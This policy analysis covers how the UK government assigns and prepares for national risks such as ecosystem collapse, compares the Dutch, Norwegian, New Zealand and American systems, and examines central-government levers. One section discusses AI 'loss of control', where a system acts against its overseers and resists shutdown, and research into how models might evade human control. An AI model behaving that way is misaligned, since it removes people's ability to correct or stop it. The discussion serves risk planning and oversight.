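In January 2026 the government released a redacted assessment of how biodiversity loss and the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten national security. Adrian Ramsay, a Green MP, attributed the document to the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. Ramsay told the Commons that the government had released it only after a freedom of information request from Green Alliance, an environmental think tank.

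The exchange took place on 10 June during a debate on national resilience (Hansard, 2026). Ramsay asked what the government was doing about the findings and when MPs would see the full version. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, promised to come back with the technical detail. He also said how seriously the government took the climate crisis, a related problem but a separate entry in its analysis of long-term risks. He named no department that would act on the assessment.

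Earlier in the same speech, Jarvis had told MPs that a single department owns each risk. That is not accurate even for listed risks, since responsibility for space weather is divided between departments.

In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that the government had commissioned a three-year research programme on warning signs and on how damage to ecosystems could affect British security and prosperity. This is a sensible next step, because planning for an ecosystem collapse requires some idea of how it would affect the UK. But the Cabinet Office named no department to turn the research into plans, and gave no date for releasing the rest of the assessment.

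Since July 2025, biodiversity loss has also been one of the 26 risks in the UK Government's analysis of chronic risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote the analysis. They judged that estimates of probability and impact work less well for slow, connected problems, so they gathered research on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped how chronic and acute risks could affect each other. They published assessments of 25 of the risks and kept the other, end-to-end encryption, under review.

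The method suits ecosystems better than a five-year likelihood score. A forest or fishery may decline for decades and then fail quickly, and the failure may affect Britain mainly through food prices, migration or conflict. Planners can use the method to consider these links without having to predict when the failure will happen.

However, an entry in this analysis carries much less obligation than one in the register of acute risks. The analysis lists risks by theme, such as environment and technology, with no column for a lead department. Officials also warn that the remedies they describe are examples and may not be current policy. A department can therefore accept everything the analysis says about biodiversity loss without having to write a plan for it.

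Several departments would have part of the work. Defra makes policy on nature and food in England, the Foreign Office deals with the countries where most of the ecosystems are, and the trade ministry runs a new centre for supply chains. None of them can protect a foreign rainforest on its own, but they could prepare for the effects of its loss on Britain. The 2023 list of lead departments has no entry for that task.

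The government lists ecosystem collapse as a chronic risk but has not publicly named an owner for it. Officials have clearly assessed the risk, and the government has paid for research on it. Preparation still appears to have no owner, because the government has not publicly given any department the duty to use that research.

### Severe harm from advanced AI

The UK government's 2023 *National Risk Register* mentioned artificial intelligence but contained no acute AI scenario. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, pointed this out in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* and argued that AI could cause sudden emergencies by making accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse. It also wanted the register to name the department or team that owned each risk, especially cross-cutting risks.

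The 2025 edition kept AI among the chronic risks, and the analysis published that July assessed AI's "use and capability" alongside cyber security and the power of large technology companies. The chronic label is reasonable for effects that build up slowly, such as lost jobs or declining trust. It fits less well with a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. A loss of control could develop over years or become an emergency within days.

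In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made no commitment, replying that the chronic risks analysis already covered AI and that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control. This is the clearest official claim that existing arrangements cover the risk, and it partly answers the criticism by showing that a department has identified the danger. But an internal register is no substitute for a national entry, which hospitals, councils and power companies can use in their own planning.

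The government published the next edition in July. The additions the Cabinet Office named include failures of digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure, interference in elections and other democratic processes, and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, but not loss of control over AI. Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common, so AI was part of the reason for the update but did not become a separate scenario.

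Officials may have left it out because experts disagree widely about the risk and nobody can put a credible number on it. But the government can write AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science published five for 2030 in the same month, and at least one involves rapid progress and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). These scenarios are meant for testing policies, not for telling emergency planners what to prepare for.

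In practice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on AI risk. It keeps the AI risk register, and its ministers are accountable for the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies how advanced models might evade human control. The institute also supports outside research through a consortium distributing up to £27 million. The published list of lead departments dates from August 2023 and has no entry for AI, so it does not formalise DSIT's role.

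In another question, in February 2026, an MP asked what mechanisms existed to coordinate preparations across government for a loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for DSIT by describing the institute's research and the government's willingness to legislate if it found serious gaps, but named no committee, plan or exercise. In a separate answer the same day, Narayan described a long-term approach to AI risks that allowed for very rapid progress. A coordinating group may exist, since ministers often give narrow answers to written questions, but DSIT had an easy opportunity to mention one.

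Severe AI harm is listed as a chronic risk and has an informal lead. In an emergency, several departments would divide responsibility for it according to the sector disrupted. This would be enough for many AI accidents, since the damage would look like an outage that the sector already plans for.

If the same system kept causing new damage, each department could restore its own services and see them fail again. Somebody would also have to find the system, work out who could shut it down and make sure it stayed off. DSIT is the obvious candidate and has much of the expertise, but neither the 2023 list nor the ministers' replies show that it has been told to prepare for that job or has the powers to do it.

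## What the centre of government can make departments do

DSIT is unlikely to plan for stopping a runaway AI system unless the centre of government gives it the job. The centre can name a lead department. In July 2002 the Home Secretary announced which department would lead on each category of emergency, and the Cabinet Office took on updating the list. Making the named department prepare is harder, because it keeps its own legal powers, staff and budget whatever the Cabinet Office thinks of its plans.

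Paddy McGuinness was deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, and resilience was part of his job. He told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that he had only three powers. He could call a meeting that people had to attend, speak to the Treasury and "mess with their money", and get the Prime Minister to reprimand a Secretary of State (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

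Only the first of these powers was really McGuinness's own, since the other two depended on the Treasury and the Prime Minister. He was in post when the government ran Exercise Cygnus and commissioned the work that followed. By his account, he could have summoned education officials to explain why they had not studied the effects of closing schools, but he could not have ordered them to finish the study.

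### Convening

People attend meetings when the Cabinet Office summons them, but a lead department cannot count on this. The energy department, for example, struggled to get senior officials to attend its space weather group.

Attending does not bind a minister to what is agreed, however. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former Security Minister who had earlier worked in the Cabinet Office, told the National Resilience Committee that departments would often reach an agreement in the Cabinet Office, only for the lead department's minister to do something quite different. She said that what the minister did usually overlooked the other departments' interests, and that it embarrassed the Prime Minister, who had been briefed on the agreed line. She also recalled that MI5 had warned a Prime Minister that terrorism was likely to increase and that nothing happened, partly because government had no easy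 way to deal with the warning.

Neville-Jones designed the National Security Council, which the government set up in 2010, to correct this. The Prime Minister chairs it, and every department with an interest can discuss a subject before the lead minister has decided what to do. Neville-Jones considers it an imperfect improvement, though she is judging her own design. It probably does help, because Secretaries of State will find it harder to abandon something they agreed to in front of the Prime Minister than something their officials agreed to.

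The witnesses disagreed about whether more committees would strengthen the centre. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the Deputy Prime Minister, argued that regular ministerial meetings create a secretariat and a programme of work, and oblige the Treasury to attend. McGuinness replied that it was hard enough to make the existing council work, and that extra committees attached to it become redundant.

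The work after Cygnus gives some support to both. A subcommittee of the council got the work started, and abolishing the subcommittee left nobody clearly accountable. But much of the work was already late by then, so a ministerial committee had not been enough to get it finished.

Officials also face obstacles that they cannot remove by meeting. De Minckwitz recalled that during the Covid-19 pandemic the work and pensions department wanted to pay vulnerable people, but the health department was not allowed to tell it who they were. Somebody has to change a rule like that before an emergency. In its 2022 resilience framework, which de Minckwitz helped to write, the government promised an action plan on sharing data in a crisis. Four years later, he was not sure that one existed.

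### Challenge

The centre has the most control over how departments describe a risk. In 2020 Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that he chaired a board that set the standards and measurements every department had to use in the NSRA. A department can dispute its score, but it has to produce one in the common format.

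The centre can therefore alter every department's scenarios by changing the method, and it may be about to do so. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that it was reviewing the NSRA's methodology, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and that it would apply the results from 2027. Hallett had asked for a wider range of scenarios two years earlier. The effect on departments' scenarios will depend largely on whether the new method requires departments to submit a range or only allows them to.

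The secretariat had much less control over plans. Hargreaves said it tracked some departments' plans very closely and others less so, and he called this an area for improvement. The secretariat expected a lead department to involve every other department with an interest, and had to "keep working quite hard" to make sure it did. He described putting pressure on departments but did not mention any power to order several of them to write a joint plan.

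Exercises also challenge departments, because they have to use their plans in front of other people. De Minckwitz took part in Operation Mighty Oak, which rehearsed a national power cut, and found it extremely useful for seeing which services would be in trouble first. He wanted the government to publish something about the results of each exercise, with an action plan that Parliament could follow up. Cygnus is a good argument for this, because hardly anyone outside government could ask about the lessons that had not been fully acted on.

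### Money

A lead department is responsible for leading negotiations with the Treasury for extra money, according to a document on the role that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released. The Treasury can refuse or attach conditions.

This gives the centre a good deal of power over new spending but less over how a department uses its existing budget. Neville-Jones pointed out that the accountable Secretary of State holds the money, and thought this was partly why responsibility is so hard to move away from departments.

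The Treasury does not examine every spending decision. Each department has a delegated limit, below which it does not usually need the Treasury's explicit consent, according to HM Treasury's *Office for Value for Money*. The Treasury planned to raise the limits for most departments in 2026–27. Higher limits should reduce paperwork, but they also give the Treasury fewer occasions to question spending.

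Preparation often costs too little to come to the Treasury's attention. Suppose a department has a limit of £20 million and employs six people to plan for a catastrophe, at a cost of £500,000 a year. If it moves them to more urgent work, its spending doesn't change, so the Treasury has no reason to notice. The health department did something similar when it moved its social care planners to preparations for leaving the European Union.

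A high score in the NSRA does not entitle a department to money either. Hargreaves gave the example of flood defences, which offer an excellent return on investment. The budget is far too small to fund every project that would improve them, and there is a debate every year about how much to spend.

McGuinness's power over departments' money was therefore probably most useful as a threat. A Secretary of State who fears a budget cut will pay attention to the Cabinet Office. But if the Treasury actually cut the budget of a badly prepared department, the department would have even less money to prepare with.

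### Audit

The Cabinet Office once intended to audit lead departments' planning. Its *The Lead Government Department and its role* (2023), an old guide that the Covid-19 Inquiry released that year, set out to describe how this planning would be "monitored and audited" to ensure a uniformly high standard.

By November 2020 the secretariat was not calling in every department's plans each year to check that they were complete. It concentrated on the most serious risks and on plans it suspected were deficient. Hargreaves told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that it was "probably fair to say" that the secretariat had no formal audit process.

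That is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it is hard to know which plans are deficient without reading them. An auditor who asked each department for its plans would probably have noticed straight away that the health department's SARS plan was missing.

The National Audit Office examines individual risks, but it works for Parliament rather than the government. Its 2026 report on space weather included some facts, such as how many officials worked on the risk, that the Cabinet Office could have collected with a few emails. The auditors can embarrass a department by publishing such findings, but they cannot order it to act, and they can study only a few risks in this much detail.

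### Escalation to ministers

Of these instruments, only escalation to the Prime Minister can force a Secretary of State to act. The Prime Minister can influence a minister's future and, together with the Chancellor, the department's budget. McGuinness told the National Resilience Committee that there was no other way to get Secretaries of State to behave appropriately, and that anyone trying to has to speak with the Prime Minister's voice.

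Hargreaves's secretariat used a milder version. It took the biggest risks through committees of officials and ministers in turn, so that departments could not quietly avoid scrutiny. It could also invoke the Prime Minister's authority. Hargreaves was clear that the Secretary of State remained accountable.

The Prime Minister's time limits how many risks officials can escalate. The 2026 register has 95 entries. A Prime Minister who spent an hour each month on a different one would take almost eight years to cover them all, and few stay in office that long. Officials therefore have to escalate only a handful, and a risk that no department has claimed is unlikely to be among them.

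A senior minister can stand in for the Prime Minister. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet minister based in the Cabinet Office, has been responsible for resilience. McGuinness thought this could work very well if the minister had enough authority and made resilience a priority. He and Neville-Jones praised Sir Oliver Letwin's efforts in that post.

But McGuinness added that even Letwin found it difficult to get the government to tell households how to prepare for an emergency, as the Nordic countries do, because people in government were afraid of alarming the public. De Minckwitz later met the same reluctance, and described intense internal battles over publicising the national alert system and a preparedness website, both of which the government did launch. A determined minister can evidently get departments and colleagues to act, but it may take years.

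### The larger role for the Cabinet Office

In its 2022 resilience framework, the UK Government created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office, who leads and coordinates the resilience system "in partnership with" lead departments. In 2025 it merged the Cabinet Office's Resilience Directorate, which dealt with long-term preparation, with its COBR Unit, which dealt with crises. The new COBR Directorate is responsible for both.

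The merger should make it easier for officials to apply lessons from crises, but it could also let crises crowd out preparation, which de Minckwitz called the poor relation of crisis response. The Cabinet Office says that in the year to July 2026, COBR supported the government's response to storms, heatwaves, two attacks, a meningitis outbreak, a conflict in the Middle East and a hantavirus outbreak aboard a ship.

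Hallett recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies. In its January 2025 response, the government agreed that the Cabinet Office should have a larger role, but "in addition to" the model, as Markson reported. Lead departments would remain responsible for catastrophic risks, while the Cabinet Office would do more to drive preparation for them and would provide leadership in the response.

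The arrangements for the response are the clearer of the two. The Cabinet Office sets them out in *The Amber Book*, the government's framework for managing crises that need coordinated action by several departments. Its summary, *The Little Amber Book*, says that the framework establishes the Cabinet Office's leadership in crises that affect the whole system and focuses on the response phase.

Such a framework might have prevented some of the confusion of March 2020, when decisions drifted from the health department to Downing Street. It would not have helped with the unfinished study of school closures, which was a failure of preparation. The Cabinet Office also still has to work through departments during a response because, as McGuinness emphasised, they hold the statutory powers.

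The main document on preparation is the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025. Under it, the government is to keep assessing the country's resilience, help the public and businesses prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that deal with emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's progress report a year later, the COBR Directorate watches for new risks, decides which to prioritise, develops contingency plans and coordinates lead departments "as needed".

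The most forceful example in the progress report is the Home Defence Programme, which prepares for international hostilities affecting the UK. The centre is speeding up departments' planning and overseeing an update of the "War Books", which set out how each department would respond to a conflict. A national exercise in 2027 is to involve everyone from local responders to ministers. Like the preparations for a no-deal Brexit, the programme suggests that the centre can get departments to plan together when ministers treat the subject as urgent. The same effort seems less likely for a risk such as a volcanic eruption that dims the sun.

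The Cabinet Office has also trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, including over 155 permanent secretaries and directors general, the two most senior grades in most departments. The training does not oblige anyone to act, but it may make senior officials less likely to see emergencies as someone else's responsibility.

The progress report is the government's account of its own work, and many of the achievements it lists are strategies, pilots and launches. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was much more critical in November 2026. It found dozens of committees, strategies, action plans and frameworks with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected to the others, and thought that the system lacked leadership. Its recommendations include a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience (summarised in National Resilience Committee,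 *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026).

### New checks on preparedness

The government now has several ways of checking preparedness that it lacked or used less in 2020. The table lists those the Cabinet Office described in July 2026. Local resilience forums are partnerships in which councils, emergency services and other local bodies plan together.

| Check | What it covers | Who does the checking | Position in July 2026 |
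|---|---|---|---|
| National Capabilities Assessment | 23 capabilities that a national response would need | Government, with a "red team" of officials to challenge the results | Assessment done; government working on the findings |
| Independent assurance panels | Plans for the whole-system crises with the highest impact | Experts from outside government | Pilot held in December 2025; full programme still to start |
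| Local Capabilities Assessment | Local forums' ability to handle particular problems | Cabinet Office and housing ministry | Pilot and three further rounds held |
| Peer review | Local resilience forums | Other practitioners | Pilots held; launch due by autumn 2026 |

The National Capabilities Assessment could be especially useful for risks that no department owns, because officials organise it by what a response would need rather than by department. For example, if the country could not cope with a large number of deaths, the assessment should show the gap even if each department thought another was dealing with it. In 2026 the assessment had a dedicated red team for the first time, supported by the Government Office for Science, to look for weaknesses in the government's view of its own readiness.

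However, officials measure these capabilities against planning assumptions based on reasonable worst-case scenarios. Before Covid-19, no scenario called for contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic, so such an assessment could have found the country's small tracing capacity adequate. The assessment is also internal, so outsiders cannot see which capabilities did badly or whether anyone has fixed them.

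The independent panels come closest to the audit that the Cabinet Office once planned. Their members will scrutinise the government's plans and make recommendations. A department could reject a recommendation, but it would have to explain why to people who had read the plan, and the Cabinet Office could then take the matter to ministers. The panels are for the whole-system risks in the NSRA, so they will not look for risks missing from it.

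McGuinness described a tougher test in banking, under a scheme called CBEST. The testers keep going until they find the point at which a bank would fail, and little blame is attached to the result. A similar test of a department's blackout plan might establish how many days the plan could last before care homes had to close. The centre would learn more from this than from a judgement that the plan was adequate, but few Secretaries of State would welcome the result.

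The government has so far been readier to check local bodies than its own departments, partly because of the law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets out what local responders have to do, while guidance describes a lead department's role. The government is reviewing the Act and expects to report in March 2027.

### The expectations of November 2026

The Cabinet Office's newest instrument is the Lead Government Department Expectations Set, which it promised in July and published on 26 November 2026. The set updates earlier expectations and follows the stages of an emergency, from anticipation to recovery, so a department can look up what applies to the stages it leads.

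The Cabinet Office issued the document as guidance, so a department does not break the law merely by falling short of it. The guidance may still influence departments, because a select committee or an auditor can now point to a published standard and ask why a department has not met it. Previously, a permanent secretary whose department had no plan for a listed risk could dispute what the lead department role required.

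Much depends on who checks the results. The Cabinet Office calls the document a basis for "self-assessment and assurance". Officials marked the Cygnus lessons generously, which suggests that self-assessment alone would be weak. De Minckwitz told the National Resilience Committee that departments cannot be left to "mark their own homework", and wanted the Cabinet Office to test their assumptions regularly. The independent panels will do some of this testing, but only for the highest-impact crises, which leaves out most of the risks in the register.

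De Minckwitz also wanted measurements that would show whether a department was better prepared than the year before, so that ministers would find it harder to note a risk without acting on it. He told the committee that he works for a company that sells risk-management systems to government, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. It is still sensible, and departments could be measured against the expectations.

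De Minckwitz's own example shows the limits of measurement. The government already checks the cyber security of public bodies through a scheme called GovAssure, and it had set a target of making them resilient by 2030. By his account, it has since postponed that target. Having a target at least lets anyone see the delay, but nobody was able to prevent it.

The most promising part of the document may be where the Cabinet Office sets out what other departments should do to support the lead department, on the grounds that they are responsible for the effects within their own sectors. An education department that might once have left pandemic planning to the health department would now have a written list of its own tasks, which officials at the centre could use when they call it to a meeting.

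The expectations are less helpful for a risk without a lead, because a department works out which ones apply to it from the stages it is already designated to lead. For example, neither the energy department nor DSIT had found a team to take on solar damage to micro-electronics. Each department can now do well when it assesses itself against the expectations for its own part of the space weather risk, while the damage to micro-electronics remains unassigned. Before the expectations could help, somebody in the Cabinet Office would have to notice the gap and get a department to take on the risk, using the same meetings, money and ministers that McGuinness had to rely on.

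## How other countries divide assessing a risk from owning it

In the UK, the Cabinet Office is responsible for noticing gaps like the one over micro-electronics. The Netherlands and Norway leave much of this task to bodies that will not have to carry out most of the plans. In 2022, the United States made assessing global catastrophes a legal duty. New Zealand's system is the closest to the UK's, but its prime minister's department has a larger role.

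| Country | Who proposes risks | Who writes the scenarios | Who must prepare | A risk that fits no ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A network of analysts, after its government client has said which subjects it needs | The same network, with outside experts | Ministries and regional authorities | The analysts can assess it, but that does not give it an owner |
| Norway | The civil protection directorate | The directorate | The ministry responsible for the sector | The directorate can analyse it and the justice ministry coordinates |
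| New Zealand | Government agencies, overseen by the prime minister's department | Mainly the agency that coordinates the risk | The lead agency and others with a role | The prime minister's department can find it a coordinating agency |
| United States (global catastrophes only) | Congress named examples and required a full list | A research organisation working for the homeland security department | The homeland security department plans for civilians' basic needs | Officials must assess it, but no agency has to take it on |

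### The Dutch analysts and their client

Seven organisations write the Dutch national risk assessment together. They are the core of the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV in Dutch), which dates from 2010. The seven are the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO, the foreign affairs institute Clingendael, the economics bureau SEO, the justice ministry's research centre and the two intelligence services. Several of them are part of the state, so the network is independent of the officials who write policy but not of government.

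For its latest assessment, the ANV network looked for threats in existing studies, asked experts, and considered what recent disasters implied. The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022) sorts these threats into nine themes and 32 categories, with at least one scenario for each type of threat. Experts scored the scenarios for likelihood over five years and for damage to six national interests, which range from physical safety to the international legal order. Damage counts as catastrophic if it exceeds 10,000 deaths or €50 billion in costs.

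The analysts also describe two kinds of danger without scoring them. Latent threats build up over 10 to 20 years, much like the UK's chronic risks. Wild cards are conceivable but less plausible events with very uncertain and probably major consequences. The wild card category lets analysts include an unlikely catastrophe without having to defend a probability for it, which would have been useful for the meteor strike that British officials left out. But the network offers its wild cards only as examples, so readers can't infer anything from an event's absence.

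This method seems to suit cross-cutting risks. The analysts identified four subjects that span several themes: climate change, the energy transition, tensions in society, and hybrid threats, in which a hostile state combines methods such as cyber attacks and disinformation. No single ministry would have had much reason to write up any of these as a whole.

The network does have a client, the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, an office of the justice ministry that commissions the assessment. *Voorzien in het (on)voorziene*, a master's thesis (Westerman, 2023), draws on interviews with people at the network, at the coordinator's office and in the regional bodies that manage emergencies. The coordinator's office had said which subjects it needed and could comment on a draft, but it had not written any scenarios. One official there had heard that ministries also saw the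 scenarios and could say whether any were missing. If so, the Dutch roughly reverse the British order, in which a department writes the draft and outsiders challenge it.

Some analysts described pressure from the client. One said that the network considered the client's expectations without simply following orders, and sometimes needed to push back harder. Another said that the body paying for the work decides what kind of product it gets. These remarks are more persuasive than the praise in the same interviews, because Westerman wrote the thesis on a placement at the network and two network members commented on the draft findings. A ministry that wants to avoid work has less chance to soften a Dutch scenario, but the coordinator's office could still steer the analysts away from a subject it did not want to hear about.

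The assessment also does not assign work. The analysts did not evaluate how well the country could withstand each threat, and the Dutch edition, the ANV's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), leaves the government to choose which threats to concentrate on. The coordinator's office then wrote a national security strategy for 2023–2029. An official there told Westerman that the office had worked from the broad themes and categories, and wondered whether writing out every scenario was worth the effort. One of the analysts thought the network could have reached the same conclusions with fewer than sixty scenarios.

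The scores are also getting old, because the experts met in January and February 2022, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ANV acknowledged that the war made several scenarios more likely, but it did not change the scores because that would have required new expert sessions. In June 2026 the assessment and the strategy were still the government-wide framework, according to the Dutch cabinet's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026). The ANV has published a newer analysis of trends, which RIVM lists under 2024. The UK's rolling updates should still keep its scores more current, provided departments make those updates.

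### The pandemic scenario the Dutch already had

By 2011 the Dutch analysts had a scenario for a severe influenza pandemic that assumed millions of infections, 40,000 to 50,000 hospital admissions and more than 10,000 deaths. Covid-19 had killed about 10,000 people in the Netherlands by September 2020, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Approach to COVID-19 crisis Part 1* (2022). The analysts had therefore warned of an emergency of about this size nine years earlier.

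The warning had little effect on plans. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator, found that the health ministry, RIVM and the municipal health services had prepared for fairly small outbreaks that affected only healthcare. It attributed this partly to their use of recent outbreaks as a guide, and noted that political attention to infectious disease had risen and fallen. RIVM had prepared for much smaller outbreaks even though it belonged to the network behind the severe scenario and housed the network's secretariat.

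The scenario had reached the people who write national strategy. When the coordinator's office drew up the 2019 strategy, it asked the health ministry how well the country could withstand a pandemic. The ministry said the country was well prepared because the ministry had manuals and held exercises. The coordinator's office accepted this without checking and listed infectious disease as needing continued effort rather than a stronger approach. The ministry could not have given a complete answer anyway, because regional bodies did most of the preparing. Ministries also had no money set aside for anything the strategy might recommend.

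This resembles the British health department's unchecked claim to have a plan for SARS. The Dutch had taken the scenario away from the department that owned the risk, but still let that department vouch for its own readiness. The coordinator's office has since acknowledged it would handle this differently.

The response also had familiar problems. The Dutch Safety Board found that exercises had never really considered the health ministry's central role. The ministry never explicitly handed the lead to the ministerial committee chaired by the Prime Minister, and the committee stayed focused on controlling infection. As the crisis meetings grew, decisions moved to informal gatherings at the Prime Minister's office and official residence. Most of the scarce equipment went to hospitals and acute care, while more than half of the deaths up to September 2020 were in nursing homes.

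The Dutch scenario was not harsher than the British one either. Its death toll fell in the "more than 10,000" band, while the UK's health department assumed 750,000 deaths from influenza in a population about four times as large. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Dutch band is the top of the scale and has no upper limit. Still, a department can evidently write a very severe scenario for a risk it takes seriously.

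### Norway's directorate and the ministries

Norway gives the national overview of risk to a permanent agency, the Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB), which has published scenario analyses since 2011. DSB's *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* (2019) contains 25 scenarios in 16 areas of risk, each with possible measures to reduce the risk. A separate DSB guide, *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019), explains the method. Three other agencies publish yearly assessments of security threats, such as espionage and terrorism, while DSB looks further ahead and covers accidents and natural hazards too.

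The 2019 scenarios include a solar storm, a long eruption in Iceland, a shortage of medicines and a global failure of grain production. The grain scenario is close to the worldwide food shortfall that has no clear owner in Britain. The directorate added supply failures as an area of risk after its 2014 edition. It was more worried about medicines than grain, because Norway makes almost no medicines itself and depends on long supply chains from China and India.

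Norwegian civil protection rests on the principle that whoever is responsible for a service in normal times is also responsible for it in a crisis, so the health ministry has to prepare hospitals and the energy ministry has to prepare the power supply. The civil protection directorate can recommend measures but cannot make another ministry pay for them.

This arrangement works less well when it isn't clear who should act on a recommendation. In the foreword to the scenarios, the director general recommends that the health sector reconsider how much medicine wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals must store, which makes clear who should act. For grain, the foreword recommends "stronger state monitoring" of the world market but doesn't name a ministry to do it. The directorate had identified and analysed the cross-cutting risk, but it still had to hope that some part of the state would take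 up the advice.

At least one sector had a way to use the directorate's work. The health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, reviewed the 2019 scenarios for its own report on health sector risks, looking for any that needed following up. British departments appear to have done less than this with the influenza scenario's consequences outside health.

It is hard to say whether the directorate's assessments led to much. Utne and Rausand, in *Risikoanalyse av pandemier*, teaching material for a Norwegian textbook on risk analysis, note that the directorate had regularly listed a pandemic among the highest-risk scenarios, yet Norway was unprepared for Covid-19. Norway's official Covid commission reached much the same conclusion in 2021, though it also judged that the country had handled the pandemic well overall.

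Grain is a more encouraging case. In 2024, five years after the directorate published its scenario, the Norwegian government began paying companies to hold emergency grain stocks. But ministers cited the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change as their reasons. The scenario may have made it easier to act once the war had alarmed people, but it was not enough on its own to get the grain stored.

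### New Zealand and catastrophes that begin elsewhere

New Zealand divides the work among government agencies, as the UK does, and runs the system from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which oversees the national risk register. Each risk has an agency that coordinates the work on it. In an emergency, a lead agency takes charge of the response, such as the health ministry in a pandemic or the police in a terrorist attack. The head of the prime minister's department chairs a committee of agency chief executives that can bring all the agencies together.

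A central department could in principle notice a risk that falls between agencies and assign it to one of them. But Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, have argued that New Zealand's risk register still leaves out the largest catastrophes. Their main example is a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Even if New Zealand were not attacked, it could lose most of its trade, and soot in the upper atmosphere could shrink its harvests.

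In *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes* (2023), Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter, and compared them on published measures of resilience. Australia, Iceland, New Zealand, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. But New Zealand's food supply depends on imports, including all its refined fuel, since the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022. If fuel imports stopped, farmers could grow more than enough food and still be unable to harvest it or get it to the cities.

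As with a worldwide food shortfall in Britain, several ministries would each have part of the problem and none would have all of it.

*Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (Boyd and Wilson, 2023) argues more broadly that national risk assessments omit almost all of the largest risks and seldom justify the choices behind these omissions, such as how many years to look ahead or which scenario should represent a risk. Boyd and Wilson counted only harm to people alive at the time and discounted future harm heavily, which should have made catastrophes look less important. The omitted risks still came out as much more important than their absence from risk registers would suggest.

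Those results depend on probability estimates that are little better than informed guesses, as Boyd and Wilson accept. They also campaign for more work on these risks. Their case for asking the question is stronger than any particular ranking, because a government that disagrees with their numbers can publish its own. They have suggested that New Zealand appoint a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who could take up a risk without waiting for an agency to propose it.

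New Zealand's experience shows that moving the work to the centre can achieve less than expected. The prime minister's department had the authority to add such a war to the register and name an agency for it, but that authority was of little use while the people who held it did not regard the risk as theirs to consider. Even for pandemics, where the health ministry was clearly in the lead, a royal commission recommended in 2024 that a central agency coordinate preparation across government.

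### The American duty to assess global catastrophes

American agencies had long dealt with separate pieces of global catastrophic risk. NASA, for example, looked for asteroids. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to look at all such risks together.

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as one of events that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide, and an existential risk as one of human extinction. It gives examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. The two officials have to report to Congress every ten years. Each report must include:

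- experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- an analysis of the most worrying threats, with the uncertainties
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years
- an explanation of what prevents a better assessment and how to overcome it.

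These rules remove two common reasons for leaving a risk off a list. The first is low probability, since the law expressly covers improbable threats. The second is lack of evidence, which in the UK can be a ground for not assessing a risk at all. American officials must instead report the lack of evidence to Congress and propose a remedy.

The Act also lists 16 sets of officials whom the two must involve, from the President's national security adviser to the head of NASA. The list includes nobody from the Department of Agriculture, the department that knows most about food. This is strange for a law written to cover neglected risks, because nuclear war, a supervolcano, an asteroid impact and severe climate change could all ruin harvests. The Secretary may add other participants, so agriculture experts could still have been involved.

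The homeland security department commissioned the first assessment from RAND (2024), a research organisation. The law set a deadline of December 2023, but the department published the assessment at the end of October 2024. Pielke (2024) wrote about it in *Global Existential Risks* about two weeks later. New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* lists the risks that RAND assessed as artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. These are the Act's examples, except that artificial intelligence represents emerging technologies as a whole.

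RAND concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Human activity affects four of the six threats, and the other two, asteroids and supervolcanoes, are natural. RAND's conclusion gives Congress a reason to act, but ten years is a long time between assessments of a growing risk. Under the statutory timetable, the department's next assessment is due in December 2033.

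The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The strategy must cover a long failure of several layers of critical infrastructure and describe how the government would work with states, charities and allied countries. Britain lacked this sort of planning for consequences before Covid-19.

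It is unclear whether the department has written the annexes. The law sets a deadline for the assessment, but the subsection that requires the annexes sets none, so officials can more easily put them off. The annexes are about looking after people once a catastrophe has happened. The job of making one less likely stays with whichever agency already had it, if any did.

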